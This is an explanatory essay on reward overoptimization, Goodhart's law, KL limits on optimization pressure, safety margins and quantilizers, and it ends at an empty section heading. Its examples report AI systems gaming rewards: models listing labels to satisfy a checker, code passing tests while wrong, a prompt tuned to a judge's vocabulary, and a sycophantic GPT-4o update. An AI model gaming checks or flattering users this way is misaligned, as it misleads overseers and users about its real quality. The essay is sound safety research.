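# Using better reward specification for safety margin instead of stronger optimization

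## The choice a better reward creates

Developers train many AI systems by reward. A program scores what the system does, and training makes high-scoring behavior more frequent. The score only approximates what the developer wants, and a system trained hard enough against it starts to score well in ways nobody intended. Developers can respond by improving the reward or by limiting the training. A developer who improves the reward then has to decide how much to limit the training.

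Suppose a company trains a chat assistant against a reward model, a second neural network that gives each reply a single score for quality, and stops when further training seems likely to do harm. The company then pays people to compare more pairs of replies and retrains the reward model on the larger collection. The new reward model makes fewer errors on comparisons the company had held back for testing. The company could now train the assistant as hard as before, which should carry less risk, or train it harder, which might produce a more capable assistant at the old level of risk, but it cannot get both gains in full.

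Meta was in roughly this position while it built its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons in weekly batches. The reward models improved as the batches came in, and Meta trained five successive versions of the assistant against them.

### Where the score comes from

The true reward is what the company wants from its assistant, and the company can only partly measure it. A careful person needs some time to judge whether a reply is helpful or factually accurate, and training requires judging a huge number of replies. So developers train on a proxy reward, a score that is quick to compute and roughly tracks the true one.

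For chat assistants, the usual proxy comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) divide into three steps in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. First, the developer collects human preferences. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had people chat with a model and, at each turn, pick the more helpful and honest of two possible replies. Second, the developer fits a reward model to those choices. The standard formula for the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^(B's score − A's score)), so equal scores give even odds and a one-point lead gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. Third, the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant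 to make replies like the high-scoring ones more probable.

The reward model imperfectly copies the human judges' preferences, and those preferences are an imperfect guide to what the developer wants. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the hired judges only about 63% of the time, and that the judges often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Collecting more comparisons makes the reward model match the judges more closely, but a model fitted to a million more choices by the same people would just reward broken links more reliably.

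Improving a reward model takes both enough comparisons and good ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model, the gold reward, in place of the true reward to supply comparisons for training smaller reward models. The smaller models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons and improved steadily after that. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested the effect of quality by training reward models on nearly all the popular public collections of comparisons, separately and combined. None did better than a model trained on the paper's own curated mixture.

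In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a verifiable reward, which a checker computes by comparing the answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), such rewards are often less noisy than learned ones but usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. They are still proxies. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) point out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that code can pass every available test and fail on inputs the tests leave out. Training then reinforces that code as strongly as correct code. Suppose that 60 out of 100 programs pass the tests, and 50 of those are correct. If 80 pass after more training but only 45 of those are correct, the reward has risen by a third while the number of correct programs has fallen.

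### What pressure does to an imperfect score

Optimization pressure is how strongly a developer selects or trains a system for a high proxy reward. The simplest way to apply it is best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n replies to the same question and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. This doesn't retrain the system, so the effect of the pressure is easy to calculate.

Suppose one reply in 1,000 has a defect that wrongly earns it the top score. Someone reading the assistant's replies at random would almost never see one. If the highest-scoring of n = 10 replies is selected, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of the ten is defective and therefore wins. With n = 1,000, the chance is 63%. The reward model is the same in both cases, and its average accuracy on ordinary replies may be excellent, but selecting from more replies makes it more likely that the winner is one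 it scored wrongly.

Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. In the popular version, a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it.

In machine learning, the typical result is overoptimization. As optimization pressure increases, the true reward at first rises with the proxy, then falls while the proxy keeps rising. Gao and colleagues measured this curve using their gold reward. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model can score well on new examples too, because the problem is in the score itself.

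In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed nearly anything users told it, then withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a companion course, OpenAI had included a reward built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this signal overpowered the main ones during training. The update did well on benchmarks and trial users preferred it, but some expert testers had said it felt off.

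Reward hacking is a related but broader term. It means getting a high proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's errors instead of doing what the developer wanted, whether or not the true reward falls. Moya and colleagues cite models that were supposed to infer a general rule from labeled examples but instead listed each example's label. The checker accepted the lists because it tested only whether the labels were correct. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a quality-control system whose pass rate with an automated judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0% after a rewritten prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change, so this was reward hacking without overoptimization in the strict sense.

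### Measuring pressure

A developer who wants to limit optimization pressure needs to measure it. Researchers use KL divergence (a statistical distance), the n in best-of-n, and the number of training steps.

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the optimized model's outputs have moved from those of the reference policy, which is the model before optimization. A policy is whatever determines a system's outputs. To estimate the divergence, we sample many replies from the optimized model and calculate how many times likelier each reply is under that model than under the reference policy. We then average the natural logarithms of these ratios, which gives the estimate in units called nats. The divergence is zero if the model hasn't changed. At one nat, replies are typically about 2.7 times likelier under the optimized model than under the reference policy.

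For best-of-n there is a formula, so n converts directly into a limit on distance:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 10 the limit is 1.40 nats, and with n = 1,000 it is 5.91. A hundred times as many samples allows only about four times the distance, and reaching 10 nats takes roughly 60,000 samples per question.

For a given reply, let u be the fraction of the reference policy's possible replies that score lower. A single draw from the policy is equally likely to land anywhere between u = 0 and u = 1. The best of n draws lands at u with density n·u^(n−1), so best-of-n makes a reply of that rank n·u^(n−1) times as likely as a single draw does. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the replies that best-of-n returns gives the expression log n − (n − 1)/n.

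*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the result, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. The calculation assumes that the n draws are all different, but some may be the same. If a model can give only two answers, each half the time, best-of-n can at most make the better one certain, a move of 0.69 nats however large n becomes. When any particular reply is very improbable, as with long passages of text, repeats are rare and the bound is close to the true value for moderate n.

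Counting training steps is a cruder measure, but it takes no extra work. Meta ran the reinforcement-learning stage of Llama 2 for between 200 and 400 iterations. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, released the version from iteration 29 of its run. Wolf and colleagues used 6,000 steps on a much smaller model. These counts can't be compared with one another, because how much each step changes the model depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the algorithm. Within a single setup, though, more steps do mean more optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

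KL divergence has limits as a common measure of optimization. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and they advise against using KL to compare methods. A model can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, or change its behavior substantially through a small, well-aimed shift. KL measures how far a model has moved, but not whether it moved toward the proxy's errors. In a small example from Wahi, a model produces three answers equally often, and the proxy overrates only the second. One change moves the model 0.28 nats and makes the overrated answer rarer, down from 33% to 15%. Another moves it only 0.013 nats and makes that answer more common, up to 40%.

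### Hold, raise or split

To keep the numbers simple, we can assume that the company with the retrained reward model applies optimization pressure through best-of-n. The old reward model wrongly gave the top score to one reply in 1,000, and the new one does so for one in 10,000. The company had been using n = 10.

| | Replies wrongly scored top | n | KL, at most | Chance that such a reply wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
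| Before retraining | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1.40 nats | 1.0% |
| Hold the limit | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1.40 nats | 0.1% |
| Split the gain | 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 2.43 nats | 0.3% |
| Raise the limit | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 3.62 nats | 1.0% |

Holding the limit means keeping the pressure where it was and using the whole improvement in the reward model to lower risk. The assistant may still get better, because a more accurate reward model also picks better among ordinary replies. A developer can hold any of the three measures (n, KL or steps) constant, but with repeated training the starting point of each round matters. Wolf and colleagues retrained their reward model over four rounds and trained the assistant for the same 6,000 steps each time. The total pressure stayed level when every round restarted from the original model, but rose when each round continued from the previous round's model, because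 the steps accumulated.

Raising the limit means adding optimization pressure until the risk is back at its old level. In the example, the company can go to n = 100, ten times as many candidates, and a defective reply wins no more often than before the retraining. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post explaining the mathematics of best-of-n, describes a similar aim. OpenAI's researchers had typically been able to take models about 10 nats from the reference policy before the true objective began to decline, and they hoped better reward models and training methods would let them go much further. Researchers call it risk compensation when people respond to a safer system by behaving more dangerously.

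The company can also split the gain between stronger optimization and a larger safety margin. At n = 30, it searches three times as many candidates as before and still cuts the risk by more than two-thirds.

A trained system's safety margin is the distance between the pressure the developer applies and the pressure at which it expects the proxy to fail. Engineers use the term in the same sense. If a cable snaps at ten tonnes and an engineer rates it for two, the margin is eight tonnes. Say the company counts a 1% chance of a defective reply as failure. Before the retraining, it was operating exactly at that point and had no margin. Afterwards, failure lies at n = 100, so holding at n = 10 leaves a margin of about 2.2 nats and splitting at n = 30 leaves about 1.2.

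Developers can't tell from a proxy's scores where it fails, whereas engineers can find a cable's breaking point by pulling samples until they snap. Moya and colleagues proved that, for verifiable rewards, a complete record of training, including every answer and score, looks the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are errors. To estimate the failure point, a developer needs evidence from outside the proxy, such as people checking a sample of the accepted answers.

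## How true reward changes with reward quality and optimization

A developer deciding whether to hold or raise a limit needs to know how much true reward each choice would bring. Measuring this is slow and expensive because the differences are small and people have to judge many replies at every level of optimization pressure. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured gold reward instead and fitted curves that researchers still build on.

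### An experiment with a gold reward

Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. A smaller language model wrote pairs of answers to the same instruction, and the answer the gold model scored higher counted as preferred. The researchers collected 100,000 of these comparisons and kept a tenth for testing. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized the language model against each proxy and used the gold model to measure how much the answers had really improved. They scaled the gold scores so that the unoptimized model's answers average zero and one unit is one standard deviation.

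One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 candidate answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Out of 100, it picked a muddled passage about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which got a higher gold score than the sponge. Gold scores on single questions jump around like this, and the pattern is smooth only when averaged over many questions.

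### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted average gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. For best-of-n, the points follow

gold reward = d(a − b·d)

and for reinforcement learning they follow

gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, a is how steeply gold reward climbs at the start, and b is how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the gain. The formulas use the square root because KL behaves like a squared distance. Early on, four times the KL buys about twice the gain.

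The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Gold reward peaks at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where selection produces no average improvement. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to that point, as the researchers note.

Gao and colleagues chose both formulas because they fit the data, but they also tested the best-of-n formula on a wider range. They settled on it after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still predicted the gold scores well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

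Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, with methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. With loose KL limits, the models did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the results, but a plain quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence for a peak is better than the evidence for any exact formula.

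Even the peak isn't inevitable. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of replies that outscore a fraction u of the reference policy's replies. Best-of-n lands at rank u with density n·u^(n−1), so its average true reward is

∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, from u = 0 to u = 1

and a larger n puts more weight on the ranks near 1. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved that this average can decline only if Q does, meaning that replies at the very top of the proxy's ranking are truly worse than some ranked below them. If the proxy's errors are bell-shaped noise, unrelated to how good the reply is, Q never turns down and more candidates never hurt. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that extreme ones are fairly common, the highest scores eventually carry no information and best-of-n does no better than a random reply.

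Gui and colleagues then tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 pairings of reward model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as the average answer. The six failures were all in code generation. With one reward model in code generation, correctness peaked when choosing the best of 2 answers and was about six percentage points lower when choosing from 32. In most pairings, overoptimization was therefore a small risk for a developer choosing from a few dozen candidates, but these results don't show what happens with 1,000.

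### What a better reward model changes

When Gao and colleagues made the proxy larger and kept the number of comparisons fixed, b fell smoothly, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same a for every proxy size, so the lower b accounted for the whole improvement. They attribute b mainly to replies that differ from those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, a proxy may keep rewarding length in answers far longer than any in that data. A lower b means the proxy is more robust to this kind of drift.

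More comparisons also helped, but the trend in a and b was less regular. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to gold reward, while training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially. The researchers also suspected that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. If it were true, a developer could use an ordinary accuracy test to judge how far the peak had moved.

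Later evidence is less encouraging. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, with rewards from a proxy judge, another language model that picks the better of two stories. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. Larger proxy judges generally produced better writers. With judges that answered directly, a 4-billion-parameter writer reached a peak Elo rating (the scale chess players use) of 1488 under a 4-billion-parameter judge and 1719 under a 14-billion-parameter one. A judge's accuracy predicted the writer's quality less well than its size did. Further training raised one judge's agreement with the gold judge from 79.2% to 82.3% on a fixed set of story pairs, but the later version of the judge produced a worse writer.

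Judges that reasoned before answering were also more accurate than direct ones at every size, yet the writers trained against them had a lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. That result deserves less weight because the gold judge also answered directly and may have favored writers trained against direct judges. When a different judge compared 80 pairs of stories, the result was nearly even. Comparing two stages of a single judge's training avoids this problem, but that is only one case. Still, a higher score on a held-out test is not enough to establish that b has fallen.

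A limit may also need to be revisited when the developer changes the model being optimized. Gao and colleagues tried two model sizes and found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. Raychev and colleagues found that, under one reasoning judge, a 4-billion-parameter writer peaked at around step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter one at around step 130. These findings may be compatible, because the first is measured in nats and the second in steps. But a developer who used the smaller writer's step count for the larger one would have gone well past its peak.

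### What holding costs near the peak

Made-up numbers show what the best-of-n curve implies for a fixed optimization limit. Suppose a = 1 and a developer's reward model has b = 0.25. Gold reward peaks at d = 2, where it equals 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.00, and the developer stops there. A better reward model then lowers b to 0.20 and leaves a unchanged.

| Illustrative case | b | d | KL | n | Gold reward | Loss term, b·d² |
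|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old reward model, at its peak | 0.25 | 2.0 | 4.00 nats | 147 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Better reward model, limit held | 0.20 | 2.0 | 4.00 nats | 147 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Better reward model, at its new peak | 0.20 | 2.5 | 6.25 nats | 1,407 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The values of n come from the best-of-n formula for KL, taken here as exact.

The developer gains 0.20 of the 0.25 available units by keeping the limit unchanged. This also leaves a safety margin of 2.25 nats, when previously there was none. Gaining the remaining 0.05 units, an increase of about 4%, requires almost ten times as many candidates per question.

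Stopping slightly short of the peak loses little gold reward because the curve is nearly flat there. If the peak is at distance D, stopping at distance d gives a fraction 1 − (1 − d/D)² of the highest possible gold reward. Stopping 10% short loses 1% of that maximum, and stopping 20% short, as in the example, loses 4%.

The developer might also be wrong about the new reward model. If b is still 0.25 and the developer raises the limit to d = 2.5, gold reward drops from 1.00 to about 0.94. Raising the limit therefore adds 0.05 to gold reward if the improvement is real and subtracts about 0.06 if it isn't. Judged by average reward alone, the developer should be at least 56% sure that the improvement is real before raising the limit.

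The loss term b·d² is how far gold reward falls below a straight line with slope a. At the peak, the loss always equals the gold reward, so a developer who optimizes to the peak each time takes a larger loss with every better reward model. Between d = 2 and d = 2.5, the line rises by 0.50 and the loss grows by 0.45, so the proxy's errors cancel nine-tenths of the gain that the extra optimization could have produced.

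This number is an average, though, so it shouldn't be treated as a measure of danger. A loss of 0.80 could come from every reply being slightly worse or from a few being much worse. The number also leaves out some of the proxy's faults. Gao and colleagues connect random scoring errors with the slope a, which is lower than the slope of the proxy's own score, but if the gold model shares a fault with the proxy, such as rewarding links that don't work, that fault appears in neither a nor b. The researchers call this mismatch between the labels and what people want the main limitation of their work.

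Holding d fixed gives up little gold reward only near the peak. If the developer had been more careful and stopped at d = 1.5, holding there would give up 6% of the possible gold reward with the old reward model and 16% with the better one. The loss also grows with repeated improvements. If b falls by a fifth five times and the developer stays at d = 2, gold reward rises to 1.67, but the peak gold reward rises to 3.05, so holding gives up 45%. That peak would be 37 nats from the initial policy, which is much too far for best-of-n, but a reinforcement learning run might get there.

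In reinforcement learning, the same improvement can also move the peak much further, because the peak's position depends exponentially on a/b. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.50 to 0.40 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20.1. A developer who stays at 7.4 nats still gets 91% of the new maximum, but the 9% loss is more than twice as large as in the best-of-n example for the same 20% fall in b.

### How much optimization a dataset supports

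Gao and colleagues didn't find a formula for how gold reward depends on the number of comparisons, which is usually what a developer buys when improving a reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified mathematical model, close to the one that *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses to study catastrophic outcomes. In this model there is a large collection of possible responses, whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response suitable with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and a KL budget of K nats. The gain in average true reward over the reference policy is then at most

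σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

so whichever of the budget and the data is scarcer sets the limit.

The proof treats the two separately. To get the limit from the budget, Aouad and colleagues start from a reference policy that chooses without regard to reward, so the reward of its choice follows the same bell curve. They then use a general inequality about KL divergence. For any quantity f, the average of f under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. They let f be t times the reward's excess over its mean, where t is any positive number. For a bell curve, the average of e^f is e^(t²σ²/2), so t times the gain is at most K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

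gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

and the right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This square root of K is the same early growth that Gao and colleagues measured.

The data limit the gain in true reward because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses. The developer knows nothing about the others, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. Only a fraction p of the 2M responses suit a given prompt, which leaves about 2pM useful candidates. Even a developer who knew these candidates' exact rewards could only pick the best one. The best of N draws from a bell curve lies, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The full proof accounts for variation in the number of suitable candidates between prompts, and has log(1 + 2pM) in place of log N.

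Aouad and colleagues also showed that a developer who takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair is guaranteed, for large M, a gain within a factor of about 1.4 of this ceiling. They advise letting the budget K grow like log(pM), because slower growth misses achievable reward and faster growth risks overoptimization.

However, the mathematical model doesn't capture the risk of overoptimization. It assumes the proxy is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, so true reward levels off as K increases but never falls. Real proxies are worse, and optimizing them can make true reward fall. So log(pM) is roughly where more optimization stops raising true reward, and the formula doesn't estimate how far true reward could fall beyond that point.

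To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site. The researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy they tried values of n up to 8,192 on new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward.

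That peak grew in line with √(log M). The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation between proxies (the R² of the fit), and for about 95% to 96% when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy without noise, a curve proportional to M accounted for only 57%. Log M fit almost as well as √(log M), and for the smallest proxy the two fits are indistinguishable. The experiment is good evidence that the benefit of adding comparisons diminishes very quickly, but weaker evidence for the advice about K, because the reported fits describe the peak's height, not its position.

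For example, suppose p = 0.1 and the developer goes from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000. The logarithm in the formula rises from log 2,001 = 7.6 to log 20,001 = 9.9, so the larger dataset supports about 2.3 more nats. With best-of-n, this means going from roughly 5,400 candidates to 54,000. The ceiling on the gain rises from 3.90σ to 4.45σ. A developer who holds K at 7.6 nats is still limited to 3.90σ, about 12% below the new ceiling.

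The 2.3 nats are the logarithm of ten and hardly depend on p. The 12% depends on p somewhat, and would be 16% for p = 0.01 and 10% for p = 1. A more cautious developer could use the guaranteed gain instead of the ceiling. This would justify about 1.15 extra nats, because the guarantee contains log(p√(2M)), which rises by only half as much.

This 12% is a reduction in the most that any method could achieve, so it isn't directly comparable with the 4% in the earlier example, which was a loss of expected reward. A developer who keeps K fixed can still gain from the extra comparisons, since a more accurate proxy gets closer to the old ceiling. But both calculations suggest that after one improvement in the reward, raising the limit would add only a modest amount of average reward.

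### Average reward and rare disasters

A developer who limits optimization for safety often worries about disasters too rare to noticeably affect average reward. Suppose that raising the limit in the best-of-n example makes one reply in a million do harm worth 1,000 units of reward. That harm lowers average reward by 0.001 units, a fiftieth of the 0.05 units the developer gains. But if the system answers a billion requests, it causes the harm about 1,000 times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn that a model can therefore seem safe in a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it is widely used.

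Experiments like those above would probably miss such a reply. Aouad and colleagues evaluated their proxies on about a million responses, 8,192 for each of 128 prompts. A one-in-a-million reply might turn up once or not at all, and the gold model would have to recognize it as harmful. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies harmful outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, for which ordinary sampling takes too much computation. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, got better estimates by searching for inputs that lead to the rare output, though they worked with small models.

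Best-of-n makes the problem worse because it selects for wrongly scored replies. If the better reward model mistakenly gives its top score to one reply in 10,000, such a reply wins about 1.5% of the time with the limit held at n = 147, and about 13% of the time at the new peak of n = 1,407. If these replies are merely useless, the average reward accounts for them properly and the peak is still the best setting. If some are dangerous but the gold model scores them as merely useless, a developer who moves to the new peak gains 4% more reward but makes the dangerous replies about nine times as likely to be chosen.

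The developer also can't rule out such replies by checking that reward is still rising. Gui and colleagues proved that if two reward models differ only in the true quality of their top-ranked fraction δ of replies, the average true reward from best-of-n differs between them by at most nδ times the full range of the true reward. If a defect affects one reply in 10,000 and n = 10, the difference is at most a thousandth of that range, which is too small to notice in most experiments. The same defect could dominate the results at n = 10,000.

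KL divergence is an average too, so rare behavior can change a lot while KL stays small. If a model gives some reply once in a billion times, and training makes it a million times more common, this adds only about 0.013 nats. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average proxy reward in this way, with almost no KL and no improvement in true reward. They found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested, so current reward models may not have this problem, but they expect that future sources of reward could.

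## Quantilizers: choosing at random among good options

A quantilizer limits how much more common any single action can become, whereas a KL limit can let a rare reply become far more common. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed quantilizers in 2015 as a compromise between imitating people and maximizing a score.

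MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of Taylor's proposal, mentions a system whose task is to make money on the stock market. A maximizer would crash the market if that earned the most, because its score counts only money. A human trader would almost never try to crash the market, but would probably earn less. A quantilizer picks from the high-earning strategies that human traders might use.

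### The algorithm

The developer supplies a proxy reward, a fraction q between 0 and 1, and a trusted distribution. The trusted distribution gives the probability of each action under some behavior the developer considers acceptable. It might describe how often people take each action, or it might be a language model's reference policy. The quantilizer then does the following:

1. Rank the actions by proxy reward.
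2. Starting from the top, add up their trusted probabilities until the total reaches q.
3. Discard every action below that point.
4. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, giving each its trusted probability divided by q.

If the last action would take the total past q, the quantilizer keeps only enough of that action's probability to reach q. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer takes an action in the top tenth 20% of the time if people take it 2% of the time. With q = 1, it imitates people, and as q approaches zero, it always takes the highest-scoring action that the trusted distribution includes.

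For a language model, a developer can approximate a quantilizer by sampling 1,000 replies, ranking them by the proxy, and returning one of the best 100 at random. Best-of-n would always return the top one. By the earlier formula, best-of-n makes a reply at most n times as likely as before, so best-of-10 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 have the same cap of ten. On average, the quantilizer's reply is at the 95th percentile of the proxy's ranking, compared with about the 91st for best-of-10.

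Taylor proved that no strategy with the same cap gets a higher average proxy reward than the quantilizer. The cap limits each action to 1/q times its probability under the reference policy, so the best strategy gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, until no probability is left, which is what the quantilizer does. With q = 0.1, it also moves further from the reference policy than best-of-10 does, with a KL divergence of log(1/q) = 2.30 nats against at most 1.40. A developer who looked only at KL would think the quantilizer riskier, although neither method can make any reply more than ten times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

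### The guarantee

Let D(a) be the trusted probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability of taking it, and c(a) its hidden cost, meaning any harm that the proxy reward leaves out. The developer doesn't need to know c, but has to assume that it is never negative. Every action the quantilizer keeps has probability at most D(a)/q, and every action it discards has probability zero, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

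Multiplying both sides by c(a) preserves the inequality because c(a) isn't negative. Adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the right side is 1/q times the average hidden cost under the trusted distribution. The argument does not depend on which actions are harmful or how badly the proxy misjudges them.

The quantilizer reaches this bound only if all the harmful actions are in the top fraction q of the ranking. If harm is unrelated to the ranking, the quantilizer causes no more harm than the trusted distribution does. A maximizer has no comparable bound, because it might always choose an action that people take only once in a billion times.

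A more sophisticated strategy can't improve on the guarantee without information about which actions are harmful. Suppose a strategy makes some action t times as likely as the trusted distribution does. If that action causes all the hidden harm, the strategy's expected harm is t times that of the trusted distribution. So to guarantee at most 1/q times the trusted distribution's expected harm, a strategy can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted distribution does.

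*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that something similar can happen to best-of-n. Let ε be the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the reference policy's replies. In the worst case, the true reward from best-of-n is at least about 0.17·ε·√n lower than what a good policy could get. The square root appears because selection can multiply the average squared error by n. With a hundred times as many candidates, this worst-case shortfall is ten times as large.

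### Holding q after the proxy improves

Suppose the average hidden cost under the trusted distribution is 0.01 and the developer uses q = 0.1. The expected hidden cost is then at most 0.10. The developer improves the proxy to count some of the harm it used to miss, such as trades that could destabilize the market, and the average hidden cost falls to 0.005. If q stays at 0.1, the bound falls to 0.05. If the developer instead cuts q to 0.05, the bound returns to 0.10, and the system chooses from the top 5% of actions instead of the top 10%.

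If proxy rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the top 10% average 1.75σ above the mean and the top 5% average 2.06σ. Choosing from the top 5% instead of the top 10% therefore gains 0.31σ of proxy reward but doubles the upper bound on expected harm.

The improvement has to reduce the hidden cost, which better test accuracy doesn't guarantee. If the new proxy still omits the rare disasters that account for most of the hidden cost, the average stays near 0.01, and cutting q to 0.05 raises the bound to 0.20.

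### Setting q from the proxy's measured error

Developers rarely know the average hidden cost or how much of it to accept, so in practice they would have to guess q. In 2023, AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen proposed deriving q from a generalization bound, an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new examples. Developers can calculate such a bound from data held back from training.

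The simplest version goes back to Taylor. Suppose the proxy differs from the true reward by at most k on average under the trusted distribution. The size of the error is never negative, so the guarantee applies to it, and the average error under the quantilizer is at most k/q. Therefore

true reward ≥ proxy reward − k/q

where both rewards are averages over the quantilizer's choices. As q shrinks, the proxy reward rises slowly while k/q grows quickly, and the best q makes the right-hand side as large as possible. The figures below are illustrative and assume that proxy rewards follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

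| Illustrative case | k | q | Proxy reward | Largest possible error, k/q | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old proxy, best q | 0.010 | 2.6% | 2.32 | 0.38 | 1.94 |
| Better proxy, new best q | 0.005 | 1.4% | 2.54 | 0.35 | 2.19 |
| Better proxy, q held | 0.005 | 2.6% | 2.32 | 0.19 | 2.13 |

When the proxy's error halves, the rule cuts q almost in half. The guaranteed reward rises, but the error the developer is exposed to hardly changes. Keeping q fixed instead halves that error and guarantees only about 3% less reward than the rule does.

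Gillen's rule caps optimization but raises the cap whenever the proxy improves. Gillen accepts this and expects the harm from proxy error to stay roughly constant as the proxy improves and optimization power increases. A developer who wanted a better proxy to reduce that harm would have to optimize less than the cap allows.

The full proposal replaces the single proxy with a probability distribution over possible reward functions. The generalization bound implies that, for ordinary behavior, this distribution gives the true reward function a reasonably high probability on average. The 1/q argument then limits how misleading the distribution can become under stronger selection. This limit rules out some reward functions, and the system chooses the mixture of policies that does best under the least favorable of those that remain. The result is often a quantilizer, but sometimes the system also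 avoids the very highest-scoring policies because their estimated values are too uncertain.

Generalization bounds can be very loose. Gillen cites a bound of about 16% on the error of a handwritten-digit classifier whose estimated true error is 1.8%. A loose bound leads to a cautious q, which lowers performance but does no harm. A bigger problem is that the measured k leaves out any fault the proxy shares with the test labels, which makes the calculated q too small.

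A commenter on the proposal objected that developers will always be tempted to let a system optimize a little more, because each small step does little damage, and by the time they notice a serious problem, the system has already crossed the threshold. Gillen agreed, but thought people might be slightly less tempted to change a q that came from theory than one picked by hand. This is plausible for arbitrary changes, but the theory also gives the developer a respectable reason to lower q after every improvement, and someone who wants a lower q can look for a tighter bound.

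### When quantilizing beats imitating and maximizing

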